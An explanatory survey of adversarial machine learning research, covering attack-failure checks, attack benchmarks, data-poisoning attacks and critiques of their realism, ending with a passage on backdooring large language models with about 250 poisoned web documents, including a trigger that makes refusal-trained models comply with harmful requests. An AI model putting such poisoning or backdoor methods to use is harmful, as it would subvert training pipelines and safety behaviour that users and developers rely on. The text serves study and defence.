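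A faster attack is no help if it fails without anyone noticing. Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. If the search breaks down, the input stays correctly classified and counts in the defence's favour. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, list six ways this can happen:

- The gradient is missing or zero.
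- The gradient is so noisy that following it does not help.
- The program returns the last input it tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the model.
- The search stops too early.
- The attack ignores part of the defence.
- The search gets stuck where even an unlimited change does not succeed.

Each problem has an automatic check and a suggested repair. The authors say they are the first to identify the last problem, but the 2013 evasion paper had already described searches getting stuck on flat regions of neural networks. The check for this problem removes the limit on how much the attacker can change the image. The attacker could then turn it into a picture of something else, so an attack that still fails must be faulty.

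They then re-tested seven published defences on 100 images each. The table gives robust accuracy under the original attack, the better of two versions of AutoPGD, and the repaired attack. AutoPGD is an attack by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein that adjusts its own step size.

| Defence | Main fault in the original test | Original attack | AutoPGD | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Missing gradients | 95% | 0% | 1% |
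| k-Winners-Take-All | Noisy gradients | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | Noisy gradients | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Only 10 steps | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Search did not converge | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Attack ignored the compression | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | Search did not converge | 75% | 2% | 3% |

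The sample shows that the checks catch known errors, but not how common bad evaluations are, because the authors chose most of these defences knowing that the original tests were wrong. The checks also found no problems in two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network, which had 0% robust accuracy, and one of a network trained on adversarial examples, which had 48%. The last defence in the table came from PRALab itself, and Demontis, Biggio and Roli helped design it.

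The authors also checked six newer defences and called all six evaluations unreliable because unlimited attacks sometimes failed. This evidence is weaker because, for five of the six, the failure affected two to five of the ten inputs checked, and they did not build a stronger attack that lowered the reported accuracy.

### Comparing the attacks

Antonio Emanuele Cinà earned a doctorate in Venice under Marcello Pelillo, with Biggio as co-supervisor, and now works at the University of Genoa. Cinà credits Biggio and the Cagliari team with much of what he knows about adversarial machine learning in the acknowledgements of his thesis, *Vulnerability of Machine Learning*.

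*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers. Researchers tend to test new attacks on models and computing budgets of their own choosing, which makes the results hard to compare. AttackBench gives every attack the same budget of 2,000 passes through the model and keeps the best adversarial example the attack finds at any point during its run.

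Its measure of quality, called optimality, starts from the security evaluation curve. For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found, and these together form the curve of an ideal attack. The score for a real attack on one model is

(B − A) / (B − A\*),

where A is the area under the attack's curve, A\* the area under the ideal curve, and B the area that would result if accuracy never fell. With B = 1.8, A\* = 0.6 and A = 0.9, the score is 0.9/1.2, or 75%. Averaging over the models gives the final score.

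Cinà and colleagues found that no attack scored 100%, and that an attack's score often depended as much on its code as on its method. When the attacker had to limit the sum of the changes, the original AutoPGD program scored about 91% on small photographs. The version in ART, a popular library, scored about 26% because it restarted the attack five times by default and used up the budget. The researchers also found programming errors that made some attacks crash.

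Two of the top-ranked attacks share authors with the benchmark. Cinà, Pintor and Biggio helped write σ-zero, which came first for altering the fewest pixels, and Jérôme Rony helped write DDN, which came first for straight-line distance. The code is public, however, and Pintor's fast attack did not come first in any category. A deeper limitation is that the ideal curve contains only what the tested attacks found, so they can all score well even if they all miss the same weakness.

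### Is it a school?

The word "school" fits the people and their working habits better than it fits their conclusions. These researchers state what the attacker wants, knows and can change, turn the attack into an optimisation problem, and draw security evaluation curves. They also publish their tools, including SecML, a Python library for security tests that Demontis, Pintor and colleagues describe in *AI Security and Safety* (2023). Their most useful habit, which goes back to the 2013 tests on neural networks, is to check whether an attack failed because it was flawed before they credit the defence.

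Other groups reached the same view independently. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that many defences merely hid or scrambled their gradients, and a year later Carlini and others published guidelines for better tests. According to Pintor and colleagues, researchers later found that 13 more defences, published after the guidelines, were less robust than their designers had estimated. Carlini then co-wrote the paper on attack failures with the Cagliari group. The paper on the fast attack had a co-author in Tübingen, and the AttackBench paper had two in Montréal.

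The group now extends beyond one university. Biggio and other members of the lab founded a security company, Pluribus One, in 2015, and several of these papers list it as an affiliation. In 2024 PRALab and the Smartlab at the University of Genoa formed a joint laboratory, the sAIfer Lab. Roli now has posts at both Genoa and Cagliari, and Demontis and Pintor are on the faculty in Cagliari.

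## How realistic are the poisoning attacks that researchers study?

When Biggio and colleagues presented their poisoning attack in 2012, they called the attacker's knowledge of the training data "generally, an unrealistic assumption". They defended the assumption because full knowledge gives a worst case and because a real attacker could collect a surrogate data set from a similar source. They also pointed out that outsiders can often add to a training database, though they can rarely access it directly. Malware researchers, for example, gather samples from public websites and from honeypots, which are machines left exposed to attract attacks.

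The argument about surrogate data is stronger than the worst-case argument, since the 2008 attack on a spam filter had already used such data. The search for the worst case may stop at a local maximum, so the damage it finds is only a lower bound on the worst case.

The 2012 algorithm assumes that the attacker controls the labels of the poisoned data, which Biggio and his co-authors called an "important practical limitation". A spam filter learns from its users, and an attacker can send them any message but cannot make them file it as legitimate. The attacker would need a message that harms the filter under the label users actually give it, and the algorithm does not impose this constraint. It also returns a list of feature values, for which the attacker must then find a real object. This is trivial for images of digits, whose features are the pixels, but hard for emails, because the software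 may have transformed the text in ways that are difficult to reverse. Biggio and his co-authors left both problems open.

### The cost of attacking a neural network

The attack, which retrains the model at every step, also becomes expensive as models grow. For a general learner with parameters w and training loss ℓ, the reasoning behind the SVM attack gives the gradient of the validation loss L as

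dL/dx_c = −(∂²ℓ/∂x_c∂w) · (∂²ℓ/∂w²)⁻¹ · ∂L/∂w.

The middle factor is the inverse of a p × p matrix, where p is the number of parameters, and computing it takes time proportional to p³. For a small image network with 450,000 parameters, the matrix has about 200 billion entries, which take up roughly 800 gigabytes at four bytes each. Some methods avoid building the matrix, but the formula still assumes that training has reached an exact optimum, and people often stop training a neural network before that.

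Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, including Biggio, Demontis and Roli, tried to get round this in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017). They used a method that others had developed for tuning the settings of learning algorithms. It replaces the exact optimum with the result of a fixed number of training steps, T, then goes through those steps in reverse, adding up how much the poisoned point influenced each one. Storing the parameters from every step would take too much memory, so the algorithm recomputes them on the way back. Its running time grows in proportion to T.

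Suppose a model has one parameter w, which starts at 0 and at each training step moves halfway towards the value x of a poisoned point. After one step w = 0.5x, and after two w = 0.75x. The attacker can calculate the effect of changing x by working backwards through the steps. For each unit added to x, the second step adds 0.5 to w. The first step also added 0.5, but the second step halves that to 0.25, so w rises by 0.75 in total. Full training would end at w = x, so w would rise by 1. The two-step calculation underestimates the effect, but the attacker can still use it to tell which way to move the point.

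In tests on spam and ransomware, the classifiers learned from 100 clean examples and up to 20 poisoned ones added by the attacker. When the attacker controlled about 15% of the training data, the error on spam rose to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and 25% for a neural network with ten hidden units.

The attack on a deeper network was much less successful. Muñoz-González and colleagues added 10 poisoned images to 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6, and attacked a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, with more than 450,000 parameters. The error rose slightly, but not significantly. In the same setting, poisoning raised the error of a simple logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, but the images designed against the logistic regression had no effect on the network. The method made it possible to compute a poisoning attack on a whole deep network, but this small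 test gave no evidence that the attack does much harm.

### Criticism from inside the group

By 2022 Biggio and Roli were criticising the field's assumptions. They co-wrote *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, with Cinà, Grosse and colleagues. Besides availability and backdoor poisoning, it covers targeted poisoning, which makes a model misclassify a few chosen inputs but classify the rest correctly.

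The paper's main criticism is that many researchers give the attacker unrealistic advantages. Some availability attacks on deep networks alter almost the entire training set, and the paper describes their success as unsurprising. Some researchers design a targeted attack for particular test images and then measure its success on those same images. Such an attack may fail when the lighting or camera angle changes. The 2012 experiments avoided this mistake by keeping the validation and test digits separate.

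Five years after the back-gradient paper, the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* reported that attacks that solve the full optimisation problem were more effective and harder to detect, but still too slow for modern networks. The simplest backdoor attack, by contrast, needs almost no computation and almost no knowledge of the model. The attacker adds a yellow sticker to some pictures of stop signs and labels them as speed limits, and the model learns to connect the sticker with that label. About fifty of the defences in the survey deal with visible triggers of this kind. The authors found no defence that anyone had tested against optimised availability attacks whose poisoned examples carry plausible labels.

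*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning: Are We There Yet?* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a shorter article with many of the same authors, answers its title's question with a no. The two papers recommend studying attackers who control a small share of the data and know little about the system, testing attacks on real applications, and testing each defence against an attacker who knows how it works. They suggest speeding up the optimisation with methods from the automatic tuning of learning algorithms, as the back-gradient paper had done. They also recommend ordinary security measures, such as restricting who can change the training data, keeping a record of changes, and collecting data at varied times and places.

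### What real attackers have done

Both papers state that poisoning already happens in practice, but their examples bear little resemblance to the attacks they survey. The best known is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 to learn from conversations with its users, and that began to make offensive statements. Users needed neither a validation set nor a gradient to cause this. Some of Tay's posts repeated what users had told it to repeat, which requires no change to the model.

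In another case, extremists tagged pictures of portable ovens on wheels as "Jewish baby strollers" to manipulate Google's image search. They changed the search results, but that doesn't show that they changed what a classifier had learned.

Biggio and Roli had already cited Tay in *Wild Patterns*, along with an accusation against the antivirus company Kaspersky. In 2015, former employees told Reuters that Kaspersky had planted doctored files to make rival products flag harmless software as malicious. Kaspersky denied it, and a disputed accusation is poor evidence that it happened. If the accusation were true, this would be the closest of these cases to the 2012 attack, because an expert attacker would have corrupted a shared source of samples to cause errors.

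Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics. Apruzzese, the lead author, worked at Laskov's university in Liechtenstein. The team searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. A security company then gave them about 9,000 phishing samples from July 2022 that its detector could not classify confidently. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The team examined a small subset of the others closely and found tricks known for decades.

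They also looked at a 2021 competition in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers tend to ignore this kind of skill when they estimate what an attack requires. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 88 dealt with adversarial machine learning, and only three of those gave a monetary cost for an attack.

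Most of this evidence is about evasion. Researchers cannot tell from a phishing page whether someone tampered with the detector's training data, and a successful poisoning attack might never be recorded in an incident database. The paper's title also overstates the evidence. In their slides, the authors ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Two later papers take the same view. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) re-examines supposedly real attacks, mostly from a list kept by the US research organisation MITRE. It doubts the risk partly because some of these were demonstrations by academics with no malicious purpose. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detection, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of an intruder using gradients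 to evade detection. It cites Apruzzese's group for this and adds no new search for evidence.

### How much training data can an attacker change?

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) examines this question through an anonymous survey of 271 people who build AI systems, conducted between April and July 2023. Of these, 71.6% said outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% said it was public.

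An attacker may still reach private training data through a public source, so the survey also asked how much of the data came from such sources. About 30% of participants used none, and about 20% used some but less than 10%. The least common range was 10–30%. But in 13 of the 16 poisoning papers that Grosse's group compared with these answers, the attacker altered 10–30% of the training data, and in the other three the attacker altered more. In 20 of the 32 backdoor papers the attacker altered 10–30%, and in the other 12 less than 10%. Even the public share overstates how much data an attacker can alter, because nobody controls all the public data that a company uses.

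The survey also found that 48.1% of participants took a model from a third party and trained it further. To attack such a company, someone who had already tampered with that model would not need the company's data.

These are self-reported answers from people recruited through personal contacts, social media and online communities, and about a fifth skipped the question on public data. Grosse also co-wrote both of Cinà's papers on poisoning, so this criticism comes only partly from outside the PRALab school.

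Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, studied availability poisoning in federated learning, where many phones or organisations train a shared model without handing over their data. They measured how much damage an attacker can do by controlling a small share of the devices. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the devices. Each device trains it on its own data and returns the change, called an update, and the server averages the updates. The attacker can train on falsely labelled data or construct a harmful update directly.

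Earlier researchers let the attacker control up to 25% of the devices. Google's keyboard app Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and his co-authors designed stronger attacks but tested them with far fewer devices. The table shows the accuracy of the shared model when the server used plain averaging with no defence.

| Data | No attack | False labels on 0.1% of devices | Harmful updates from 0.01% of devices |
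|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust. That conclusion is reasonable for attacks that use false labels, but harmful updates from one device in 10,000 lowered the model's accuracy on handwriting by ten percentage points. For an app with a billion installations, an attack at that rate would still require 100,000 compromised phones.

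Their results with defences are more convincing. One simple defence limits the length of each update. If an update u is longer than a threshold τ, the server multiplies it by τ/‖u‖, so an update ten times the threshold shrinks to a tenth of its length. With existing defences in place, attackers who controlled 1% of the devices reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which runs such a system, but the team tested the attacks on standard research data. The study did not cover backdoors.

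### Backdoors from a few hundred documents

Developers of large models train on data collected from the web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes two ways to get malicious examples into such data and examines ten popular data sets. Some data sets are lists of web addresses, and the content at an address can change after the curator has checked it. Others use periodic snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia, so a malicious edit only has to be present when the snapshot is taken.

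For the first problem, the researchers propose publishing a cryptographic hash (a digital fingerprint) of every item so that users can detect changes. For the second, they suggest taking snapshots in random order or giving moderators time to undo bad edits first. They warned Wikipedia about the weakness. They showed that an attack on a web-scale data set was feasible, but they knew of no real one.

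Even with this kind of access, the attacker controls only a tiny share of the data. Earlier work on poisoning language models had assumed that attackers could poison a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. A model with 13 billion parameters might learn from 260 billion tokens, which are words and word fragments. At about 1,700 tokens per document, 0.1% would be roughly 155,000 poisoned documents, and attacking a larger model would take more.

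Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, which included Carlini, came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to try to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

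The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted an increase of 50 after the trigger as a success, and the increases exceeded 200.

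The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other tests. In one, the researchers continued training an existing model so that a trigger switched its output from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned models that normally refuse harmful requests so that they complied when a trigger was present. These results weaken the argument that large training sets protect a model by diluting the poisoned examples.

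Souly and colleagues call their gibberish attack "denial of service", but it is a backdoor, because the model works normally for anyone who does not use the trigger. Its success therefore does not show that availability poisoning is realistic. One reason so few documents are enough is probably that the trigger appears nowhere else, so the clean data do not weaken what the model learns about it. To make a model worse in general, an attacker has to outweigh all the clean data on the same subjects. The poisoned documents also needed no optimisation. Each was ordinary text followed by the trigger and random tokens, which is closer to the yellow sticker than to the gradient search of 2012.

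The experiments have other limits. The largest model was small compared with leading commercial systems, and gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. In the language-switching test, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. The researchers also put the poisoned documents in the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get enough of them past any filtering the developer uses.
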